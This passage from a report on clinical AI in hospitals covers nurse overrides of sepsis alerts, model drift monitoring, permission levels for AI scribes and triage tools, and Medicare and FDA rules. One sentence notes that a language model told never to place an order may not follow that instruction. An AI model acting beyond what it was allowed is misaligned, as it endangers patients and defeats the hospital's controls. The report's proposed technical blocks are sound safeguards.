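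In this example, the recommendation was made without consulting the nurse, who knew about the late meal. A missing entry can mean that a nurse forgot something or deliberately avoided it, and the software treated it as an omission. A call to the nurse would have prevented the harm, which is a good reason to include the bedside nurse in any process that leads to treatment. Rossetti also notes that nurses are in an awkward position because they may be asked either "Why didn't you use your clinical judgment?" or "Why didn't you follow the protocol?"

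### The BioButton at UC Davis

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a small chest sensor that continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. The hospital called the device "transformational", but nurses complained that its alerts gave them too little information. Melissa Beebe, a registered nurse who has worked there for 17 years, told Scientific American that the alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing.

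Beebe represents the California Nurses Association, the nurses' union, at the hospital. She had asked for a formal discussion before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how fast they were expected to respond. She says managers had few clear answers. They told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding strokes early, a particular danger for these patients. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. Earlier signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking up, which the BioButton did not measure.

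The hospital stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses were noticing the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device was. UC Davis Health said it had piloted the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

The two accounts are consistent on the main point, and the pilot served its purpose by preventing a wider rollout. But the hospital could have learned some of this sooner. Staff could have checked Beebe's objection about strokes without a trial, by comparing the early signs of a stroke with the device's list of measurements. And without an agreed response time, a nurse could not tell whether to respond to an alert immediately or when time allowed.

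Continuous monitoring may still be useful despite the BioButton's failure there. In the trials that Yin and colleagues pooled, it had the most favourable odds ratio for death, 0.70, but the interval ran from 0.36 to 1.29. They separately estimated that the direct comparisons included only 11% of the patients needed to detect a 20% reduction in deaths. Hospitals that already monitor patients closely, as in the UC Davis pilot, may also have less to gain than ordinary wards where nurses measure vital signs every few hours.

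### When the clinician is wrong

Overrides can also harm patients. If a sepsis alert is correct and a nurse dismisses it because the patient looks comfortable, treatment may start hours late. At Michigan, Epic's original model flagged 183 patients whose antibiotics were delayed. Those alerts could have helped, but only if someone had taken them seriously even though most of the model's alerts were false.

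Experienced nurses notice things that a model can't. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack much of what clinicians observe, such as how patients walk and answer questions. But a nurse who has just started a shift may never have seen the patient before, and software can detect a slow rise in breathing rate over eight hours more easily than three people who each saw the patient once. Both the nurse's impression and the alert are therefore imperfect, and when they conflict, the safest response is often to check the patient again.

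Hospitals can make that second look routine. A nurse who dismisses an alert could choose a reason from a short list, such as "already treated" or "examined, no sign of infection", and set a time to check again. If the patient's risk keeps rising, the software could send the next alert to someone who has not already decided that the patient is fine. Recording reasons takes time, so a hospital with dozens of false alerts per shift may have to reduce their number first. Otherwise, nurses will soon pick the first reason on the list out of habit.

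Someone should also read the reasons staff give for overriding alerts. If staff keep citing "on dialysis" when they refuse to give fluids, the hospital should change the protocol. If chart review shows that patients dismissed as "already treated" often had no antibiotic order, it should retrain staff or change the wording. Reviewing only the overrides will miss cases like the one Hart describes in which the nurse complied. Reviewers should therefore also read some charts of patients treated because of an alert and check whether they needed the treatment.

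## How does a hospital notice that a model has got worse?

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from Epic's original sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 three to four weeks earlier, and the problem came from a change in the patients, not in the software.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that this model generated at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of inpatients who triggered an alert on an average day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

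Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains some of the rise in the percentage, but not the rise in total alerts, which probably came from patients with COVID-19. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call Michigan's alerts spurious because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that turned the model off. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were false.

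Nurses noticed this failure because the alerts multiplied within weeks. In other cases, clinicians may see only a gradual loss of reliability, which leads to missed deterioration in patients or unnecessary tests, warns Gena Lawday, a nurse and chief quality officer at UVA Community Health in Virginia, in the Becker's Hospital Review article *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*.

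### What can change

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the United Kingdom's regulator of medicines and medical devices. It classifies drift by whether the change is in the model's inputs (X), in how common the outcome (y) is, or in the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, P(y | X).

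A renamed laboratory field is a change in inputs, or covariate drift. Suppose the laboratory renames its lactate result in the EHR, but the model still uses the old name. The 71-year-old patient with pneumonia has a worrying result, but the model treats it as missing, and her estimated risk stays below the threshold. Nobody receives an alert or sees an error message. Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine EHR updates can change the definitions of a model's inputs in this way. Changes to equipment can have a similar effect. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast screening that called back three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machines, although the AI had not changed.

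Target drift is a change in how common the outcome is, and a new patient population can cause it. Suppose a hospital opens a cancer ward, and the share of its patients who develop sepsis rises from 2% to 5%. The PPV of a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would rise from 14% to 30%, although the model would be no better at recognising sepsis. In practice, the new patients would also differ in age and illness, so the model's inputs would shift too.

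A new definition of sepsis can change the correct answer for the same chart. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. At Mass General Brigham, more than twice as many encounters met the Sepsis-3 definition as met SEP-1, so a model fitted to SEP-1 would be wrong about many patients under Sepsis-3.

A change in clinical habits can have the same effect without a new definition. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that learned to associate a physician's order for a lactate test with sepsis. If a new policy requires the test for many more patients, the order no longer suggests that a physician is worried.

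Rotalinti and colleagues suggest finding the cause of a suspected problem by checking whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether labels or definitions have. This order is sensible for an investigation, but a hospital needs other measures to detect a problem in the first place, because assessing performance can take months.

### From daily checks to chart review

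Hospitals can combine fast checks that give weak evidence with slow ones that give stronger evidence. The delays in the table are rough.

| What the hospital checks | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or shifted inputs | Hours to a day | An input can change without affecting accuracy |
| Number of alerts | Days to a week | More alerts may only mean sicker patients |
| Calibration | Weeks to months | Depends on how staff record outcomes |
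| Sensitivity and PPV against reviewed charts | Months | Needs trained reviewers and many charts |

For the first check, software records each day how many patients have a value for each input and what the typical value is. If 40% of ward patients had a lactate result last week and none has one today, someone should call the laboratory. A sudden jump in the typical value can reveal a change of units. A normal creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, for example, becomes 88 in micromoles per litre, which a model designed for the old unit would process as severe kidney failure. *Monitor for value*, a playbook from the digital medicine organisation DiMe, includes daily input checks in its minimum monitoring for any AI tool in routine use. The checks should also cover nurses' entries, since an AI scribe can change how often nurses fill in a field.

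Alert counts are almost as fast, and they can reveal problems that no input check was designed to find. Tracking both the total number of alerts and the share of patients who trigger one is best. In the week after the first COVID-19 case, the share rose at the 24 hospitals, but the total didn't because the number of patients was already falling.

To check calibration, evaluators have to wait for outcomes. They should compare predicted and observed risk separately for patients with low, medium and high estimates, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

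Chart review is the slowest check, but it gives the best evidence of whether the alerts are correct. Reviewers can measure PPV by reading only the charts of flagged patients, but sensitivity also requires a search for missed cases among the rest. Both need large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 20% to 15%, a hospital has to review about 900 alerts from before the change and 900 from after it. At five alerts a day, it would take six months just to collect the second group. (AI scribes need a different kind of monitoring, mainly repeated audits of notes.)

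### Telling a real change from noise

Alert counts vary from week to week even when nothing is wrong. A control chart shows how much variation to expect. The evaluator calculates the average from a stable period and draws a limit on either side of it, usually three standard deviations away. For a percentage, the limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the average share of patients with an alert and n is the number of patients in the period being checked.

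The weekly counts published by Wong and colleagues are enough to draw such a chart. In the eight weeks before the week of the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0% and ranged from 8.5% to 9.6%. In the week of the first case it was 9.4%, still within that range. The following week, the hospitals averaged 8,593 patients a day, which put the chart's limits at 8.1% and 10.0%, and the share was above the upper limit at 10.6%. It then rose to 15.2% and 20.5%.

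A chart of all 24 hospitals would therefore have given a signal about two weeks after the first case, one or two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. The formula assumes that patients are independent, but someone who stays for ten days is counted ten times. Limits based on the actual variation between the eight weeks are a little wider, but 10.6% is still above the upper limit of 10.3%.

A single small hospital would have noticed later. With 100 inpatients, the upper limit is about 17.6%, so both 10.6% and 15.2% would have looked like random variation.

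Setting the limits at three standard deviations keeps false alarms rare. If the measure follows a bell curve, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. A hospital that checks one measure every week would have a false alarm about once in seven years, but one that checks 50 measures every week would have one about every seven weeks. With limits at two standard deviations, the hospital checking 50 measures would have two or three a week.

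Wide limits can miss a slow change, so evaluators often add a second rule, such as investigating when eight points in a row are on the same side of the average. They should also keep the original baseline, because if they recalculate the average every year, a model that generates slightly more alerts each year may never cross a limit.

### Good ranking, wrong numbers

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports such a slow rise at one of the two German hospitals it studied. The researchers trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier records, then tested them, unchanged, on records from later years. Hospital M is a community hospital, and hospital H specialises in heart disease and diabetes.

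| Sepsis model at hospital M | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at hospital M and slightly for sepsis at hospital H, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes but kidney injury from laboratory values. If so, some of the shift came from changes in coding rather than in the patients.

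An AUROC can't reveal a calibration problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a change in charting raises every estimated risk by half. A patient at 13% moves to 19.5%, and one at 7% moves to 10.5%. The order is the same, so the AUROC is the same. But if the hospital sends an alert at 10%, patients whose estimated risk was between 6.7% and 10% now trigger one too.

At hospital M, the share of patients with an alert rose by almost half, although the threshold stayed fixed and sepsis was equally common in 2018 and 2021. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV could have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The researchers link the extra alerts to patient records, which contained more observations each year. That can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew at hospital H, where the share of patients with an alert stayed near 13%.

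The researchers used the net benefit calculation from decision curves and found no significant loss of clinical utility. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the calculation gives little weight to false alerts. The sepsis threshold at hospital M was an estimated risk of 2.67%, and at that level about 36 false alerts count the same as one missed case. Five more false alerts per 100 patients therefore barely affect the result, although they may matter to the nurses who answer them.

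Drift can also lead to more missed cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and compares its results in those years with those in 2017 to 2019, using a threshold of 10%. For every 100 later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

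Many hospitals may not be checking whether their models have got worse. In a survey of 230 healthcare machine learning leaders in the United States and Europe, 76% said they monitored accuracy or discrimination but only 39% tracked calibration, according to Black Book Research's *Healthcare Machine Learning Hits Production Scale as Governance Falls Behind* (2026). The source is a press release from a market research company, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

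### When a useful alert makes the model look worse

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Nurses respond to the alerts by examining the patients, physicians start treatment early, and 15 of the 30 do not deteriorate. The hospital then counts 15 events among 100 flagged patients, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 15%. The PPV was 30% in the silent trial, when staff did not see the alerts. It has halved because the alerts led to care that prevented deterioration, even though the model has not changed.

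If another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert in each period, sensitivity also falls, from 60% in the silent trial (30 of 50) to 43% now (15 of 35). The model's risk estimates also appear to be twice as high as they should be. A model that had really become less accurate, and whose alerts helped nobody, could produce the same figures.

With a definition such as Sepsis-3, the error can go the other way, because the orders that an alert prompts also count towards the diagnosis. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that early treatment can simultaneously change patients' physiology, clinicians' orders and the relation between inputs and labels. They regard working out how much each change contributes as an open problem.

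Retraining the model on these records could harm patients. The new version would estimate the risk for patients like the 100 at 15%, when it is 30% without an alert. At a threshold of 20%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts, and the 15 whom early treatment would have saved could deteriorate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of monitoring research, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful decisions to retrain.

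A hospital could learn what happens to flagged patients when staff get no alert by withholding some alerts at random. Out of 1,000 alerts, the software might hide 100. If about 30% of those 100 patients deteriorated, compared with 15% of the other 900, this would suggest that the model's PPV was still about 30% and that the alerts prevented about half of the events. With only 100 patients, the 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

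But about 15 of those 100 patients would deteriorate because the hospital withheld a warning. Staff who have come to rely on the model might also take the absence of an alert as a good sign, which could leave a patient worse off than if the hospital had no model. Most randomised trials have not shown that alerts save lives, so a hospital that doesn't know whether its own alerts help has a legitimate reason to test them, with approval from an ethics committee and a rule for stopping early. A hospital that is confident its alerts prevent half of all deteriorations does not have that reason. Withholding alerts is therefore more defensible in a short trial than as permanent monitoring.

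Randomising the threshold affects fewer patients. The software might randomly assign some patients a threshold of 8% and others 12%, instead of using 10% for everyone. Patients with a risk above 12% would always trigger an alert, and those below 8% never would. Chance would determine alerts only for patients in between, for whom the hospital was probably already unsure whether an alert was useful. But the results would not show how much alerts help the patients at highest risk.

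An evaluator can get similar evidence without randomising by comparing patients just above the existing alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 10%, a patient scored at 10.2% is almost the same as one scored at 9.8%, except that only the first triggers an alert. This comparison needs many patients close to the threshold.

Process measures don't require withholding alerts. The hospital records whether a nurse examined the patient promptly and found a new problem, and how soon treatment began. Chart reviewers can also judge whether the patient was already getting worse at the time of the alert. They might then count some of the 15 patients whom treatment saved as correct alerts, but they can't know for certain who would have deteriorated without treatment. Counting every treated patient as a correct alert would be a mistake, because unnecessary antibiotics would then improve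 the model's score.

The timing of a change also helps identify its cause. If PPV halves in the month the alerts go live while inputs and scores stay steady, treatment is a likely cause. If it halves two years later, just after the laboratory changes its equipment, drift is more likely. A hospital should keep the results of its silent trial so that it can make this comparison.

### Which hospitals check their own models

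Nong and colleagues published the best-known American figures in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of hospitals evaluated theirs for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues report much higher figures for 2024, with 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. The gap probably depends on how many models a hospital had to check to be counted. For 2023, Chang and colleagues found that 63% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which is close to Nong's result.

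Some kinds of hospital evaluate their models much less often than others. The 2024 figures below appear to count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
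| Uses the leading EHR vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked their models' accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in a health system but went from 44% to 41% among independent ones, widening the gap between the two groups.

Whether a hospital tests its models depends largely on money and staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. These hospitals therefore often lack the means to test the models they buy, even though they have the most reason to. *A framework for safe, ethical,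 and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, concludes that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and AI-trained staff for continuous supervision, and that it is especially difficult for smaller hospitals.

A "yes" in these surveys may also give little information about what a hospital checks. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American health leaders in May and June 2026. Of those using products from outside companies, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functions, while others meant tracking accuracy and bias over time.

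A small hospital can still check inputs and count alerts with little more than a daily report and someone to read it. Chart review is harder to manage, but several hospitals with the same model could share it. Outside help may also be coming. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit, is looking for American hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment, and will work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to track those devices.

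### Who owns a model, and what triggers a review

More than half of the hospitals that Chang and colleagues surveyed named at least three bodies accountable for evaluating models. This arrangement works only if one person is responsible for noticing a problem. DiMe recommends a named steward for each model, along with a board of clinical, technical and quality leaders. Lawday says that most organisations have defined owners for monitoring medicines and equipment but may have none for AI. The steward needs a clinical partner on the wards, because someone who watches the data may not know that nurses have stopped answering the alerts.

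Rotalinti and colleagues write that emerging regulatory guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring after deployment. But a manufacturer won't know that a hospital has renamed a laboratory field unless told, and the same kind of model behaved differently at the two German hospitals. The contract should therefore require the hospital to report such changes and the vendor to announce every new version.

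Three kinds of event should trigger a review:

- A scheduled date arrives, perhaps once a quarter for a sepsis model and once a year for something less risky.
- The hospital changes something the model depends on, such as its EHR software, laboratory equipment, standard order sets, patient population or definition of the condition.
- A measure crosses its control limit, a patient comes to serious harm, or staff report that the alerts no longer make sense.

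Finlayson and colleagues ask frontline clinicians to report changes in equipment, documentation templates and practice that the committee might miss. They also say the committee should make reporting easy and tell staff what it did about each concern. A nurse who has reported bad alerts twice without getting a reply may stop reporting them.

This monitoring takes time. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds at least 12 a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. If each feature needed four hours of review per quarter, the 70 would take 1,120 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. After another year at that pace, the work would triple. Mount Sinai Health System in New York has a separate team that concentrates on its higher-risk tools. The review *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after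 hospital operational AI deployment* found evidence that monitoring takes resources but detects problems that hospitals can correct. It found much less evidence on what the work costs.

### When to recalibrate, suspend or retire

Rotalinti and colleagues propose setting two limits in advance, one that prompts a warning and one that requires action. A sudden, large drift in a triage or diagnostic tool may justify suspending the tool immediately. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small drift.

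The remedy depends on the cause. If a field has a new name, the hospital should reconnect it and leave the model alone. If the model still ranks patients well but its estimated risks are too high or too low, recalibration can fix it. The researchers who studied the two German hospitals used a common method called Platt scaling, which can take the form

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the model's original risk, q is the corrected risk, and a and b are numbers fitted to recent patients. With a = −0.7 and b = 1, for example, a risk of 20% becomes 11%. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order. The hospital then has to check its alert threshold, because the same 10% now selects different patients.

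If the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed, the model usually needs retraining. If the definition of sepsis has changed, the developers should relabel the older records before retraining, or the model will learn from two definitions at once.

DiMe's playbook treats a retrained model as a new clinical tool that needs the same validation as the original. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have developed AEGIS, a framework for deciding whether to approve a new version, according to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*. Under preset rules, the new version is approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review or rejected. A separate alarm can warn of signs of trouble in the version already in use. Hospitals may find such rules hard to apply to purchased software. In the Black Book Research survey, only 32% of organisations revalidated every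 major new version, and only 22% could keep a vendor's previous model if an update did worse.

A hospital should be able to suspend a faulty model quickly. Health Data Management reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urges buyers to decide in advance who can take a device offline. If a faulty laboratory connection makes a model flag every patient at two on a Saturday morning, the person on call needs the authority to stop the alerts without waiting for the committee's next meeting. The hospital also has to tell staff that the alerts are off and what replaces them, such as a scheduled sepsis check by nurses. Otherwise, staff may assume that the model is still monitoring patients who have no alert. Before restarting the model, the steward should know what caused the fault and have run the repaired version silently.

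A model should be retired if repairs don't work, if its alerts take more staff time than the benefit justifies, or if something better is available. Few hospitals have published accounts of retiring a model, and the *Hidden labor* review found direct evidence of permanent retirement in only one case. After the alert is turned off, the score may still appear on the chart or feed another program, so the steward should find and remove those uses too.

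## What may a tool do without a clinician?

After testing a tool and arranging to monitor it, a hospital still has to decide how much the tool may do before a person steps in. The same sepsis model can put a coloured marker on a chart, fill in an order for antibiotics or start a treatment protocol. If the alarm is false, a clinician can dismiss the marker after a glance, but the protocol may give the patient a drug she doesn't need.

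### Seven levels of permission

The table runs from the least independent use to the most. The levels are a way to organise hospital policy, not legal categories.

| Level | Example | Who confirms | Technical block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display data | Shows a patient's last six breathing rates | Nobody, beyond the nurse who recorded them | Read-only access to the chart |
| Summarise | Condenses three past admissions into a paragraph | The reader, against the original entries | No permission to save the summary as a chart entry |
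| Draft a note | Writes up the emergency visit | The clinician who provided the care | The note stays a draft until that clinician signs it |
| Suggest a diagnosis or urgency level | Proposes triage level 2 | The triage nurse or treating physician | The field stays empty until the clinician enters a value |
| Prepare an order | Fills in blood cultures and an antibiotic | A clinician with authority to order them | The laboratory and pharmacy receive nothing before the signature |
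| Trigger a pre-approved protocol | An alert leads to a lactate test | A nurse checks that the patient fits the protocol, and a practitioner signs afterwards | The software can start only listed orders, and stops if the chart shows an exclusion such as dialysis |
| Act alone | Passes an unanswered alert to the charge nurse | Nobody beforehand; the model's steward reviews the log | A short list of allowed actions, a cap on their number and an off switch |

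A confirmation step is a technical block only if the software can't get past it. A tool usually connects to the EHR through an account with its own permissions, like an employee's. If that account can save drafts but not sign them, a faulty AI scribe can't put a bad draft into the legal record. Telling a language model never to place an order is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may not follow the instruction. The hospital can test its blocks in a copy of the EHR by trying to sign a note or release an order from the software's account, and every attempt should fail.

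Staff can also remove a block by changing a setting. *Decision support interventions* (2024), from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), requires federally certified EHR software to let a limited set of identified users, chosen by role, configure certain decision support. A hospital can likewise limit by role who can change the setting for each block. The person on call needs to be able to switch off a faulty alert at night, but nobody should be able to switch off the signature requirement for an antibiotic.

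Several tools with limited permissions can together act without a clinician. Suppose a scribe records a spoken breathing rate of "twenty" as "twenty-eight" and saves it without waiting for the nurse. The alerting model uses that value and raises the patient's estimated risk of sepsis above the threshold, and the alert automatically releases an order for a blood test. Each tool did only what the hospital allowed, yet the patient's blood is drawn before anyone has checked the number. A hospital should therefore find the last point in the whole chain at which a person can stop it.

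### Limits for a scribe, a triage tool and a sepsis alert

Most AI scribes belong at the third level. Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach, for example, requires nurses to review and correct a draft before it enters the record. The EHR can enforce such a policy if it stores the text as an unsigned draft, but not if a clinician pastes text from a standalone scribe into a blank note, because it then can't identify the text as an AI draft.

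A scribe moves up two levels if it also turns the conversation into orders. A physician might say, "We'll start amoxicillin, unless that penicillin rash was a real allergy," and the software could prepare the amoxicillin order but leave out the caveat about the allergy. The prescriber should have to sign the order separately from the note, because if one button approves both, it is easy to approve the drug while thinking only about the note.

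If a triage tool shows "level 2" before the nurse has decided, the nurse's confirmation may only repeat the suggestion. The hospital can instead have the nurse enter a level first, then show the tool's suggestion only if it differs. This takes a few more seconds when the two differ, but it records the nurse's own judgement.

The hospital can also let the software propose only more urgent levels, because a critically ill patient whom it wrongly moves down may wait for hours without close observation. A patient whom it wrongly moves up delays the people behind, and if it moves too many up, the second level fills and the sickest patients in it wait longer.

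The responses to a sepsis alert can require different levels of authority. A nurse can repeat the vital signs without an order. A standing protocol might let the nurse draw blood for a lactate test and cultures, while antibiotics and large volumes of fluid would still require a prescriber's order. The division depends on how much harm each response could do if the alert were false, since an unnecessary blood test is less dangerous than a litre of fluid for a patient whose kidneys have failed.

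A more permissive protocol would give the first dose of antibiotics automatically, so a patient with sepsis wouldn't have to wait for a busy physician. But at a PPV of 14%, 86 patients without sepsis would receive the dose for every 14 who have it. Some of the 86 will have another infection that needs antibiotics, and others will receive a drug that can only harm them. Having a nurse examine the patient and call the physician directly avoids many of these doses but adds a short delay.

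### What Medicare requires a person to sign

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, requires hospitals to meet its conditions of participation. The conditions that determine who must sign records and orders predate AI scribes but still apply.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must authenticate the record entry about it. If a tool drafts a note about a patient's lung sounds, the nurse who listened to them therefore has to approve it, and a physician who never examined the patient can't approve it for the nurse. The practitioner who gave an order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, must sign it, within the limits of state law. *Order Authentication Requirements* (2025), from the Medicare contractor Noridian, quotes the same rule. The regulations also require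 a registered nurse to supervise and evaluate each patient's nursing care. An alerting model can help that nurse decide whom to see first, but it can't do the evaluation.

Standing orders are the main way to begin treatment without waiting for a signature. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, uses the term broadly. CMS's guideline for inspectors, *A 0457*, notes that hospitals have no standard definition and applies the term to order sets and protocols as well. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) sets these conditions for using them:

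- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved the orders.
- The orders are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The hospital reviews them regularly.
- A practitioner responsible for the patient dates, times and authenticates them promptly in the record.

A practitioner may sign a standing order after the treatment is given. In an older letter, CMS wrote that documentation should not delay an effective emergency response. It expected staff to enter the order as soon as possible after carrying it out, and the patient's physician to authenticate it. If a nurse gives fluids under a protocol at 9:10 and the physician signs at 10:30, the signature comes too late to prevent harm, so the nurse's examination and the protocol's written exclusions have to prevent it.

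The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows hospitals to give drugs under standing orders only if the orders meet these conditions. Otherwise, a practitioner authorised by state law must sign the order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) makes an exception for influenza and pneumococcal vaccines, which staff may give under a physician-approved hospital policy after checking for contraindications. This exception is a useful model for AI because the hospital approves a narrow treatment in advance but still has someone assess each patient.

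When an alert starts a protocol, the alert threshold becomes part of the treatment policy. In an earlier example, lowering the threshold raised the number of flagged patients from 120 to 250 in 1,000. If every alert starts a protocol, that change would more than double the number of patients the protocol covers, even though its approved text stayed the same. Informatics staff often control the threshold, so the hospital should require the medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders who approve the protocol to approve any change to the threshold too. A new version of the model can also change how many patients are flagged, so it needs the same approval.

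### When decision support is a medical device

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be one. A law passed in 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026, and the FDA lists it as final, although its guidance is not legally binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

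1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

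Registered nurses count as health care professionals under the guidance, so software that advises a nurse instead of a physician can still meet the third criterion. The agency's examples show how small differences in function change whether software meets the criteria.

| What the software does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists guideline-based test and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
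| Suggests several intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood results | Not a device, on the same condition |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
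| Analyses the record for sepsis or stroke and sends an alert | Device |
| Analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration | Device |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre | Device |

The fourth criterion is the most important for alerts. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing values. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or show which variables influenced the recommendation, even though the decision isn't urgent.

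Time pressure alone can make software fail the criterion, because the FDA considers a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Listing the reasons for a sepsis alert therefore does not make the software exempt, though it does make the alert more useful to a nurse.

Developers have some room to argue about what counts as urgent. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the time limit from its discussion of the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time-critical". A list of patients at risk of deterioration that a team reviews twice a shift is less urgent than a message to a nurse's phone. But a model that analyses hourly readings would still be a device, because the FDA considers repeated measurements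 a pattern, and software that analyses patterns fails the first criterion.

Emergency triage tools that suggest a level on the Emergency Severity Index are not among the examples. They probably count as devices when they use a patient's information to decide how soon she needs care, because the decision is urgent and the nurse has little time to study the reasoning.

A scribe that only restates a conversation makes no recommendation, and the guidance lists patient summaries among functions that can be exempt. The scribe might not be exempt if it added "consider a blood clot in the lung" when nobody had mentioned one. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to reconsider whether documentation tools that also generate clinical content are outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

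If software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis tool through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The announcement, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, calls the tool the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive this clearance. If the company is right, the hundreds of hospitals already using Epic's revised model in August 2025 were relying on a sepsis alert without such a clearance. A hospital therefore can't infer from a product's wide use that the FDA has examined it.

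Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a specific regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use for their own patients, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### What the FDA may do next

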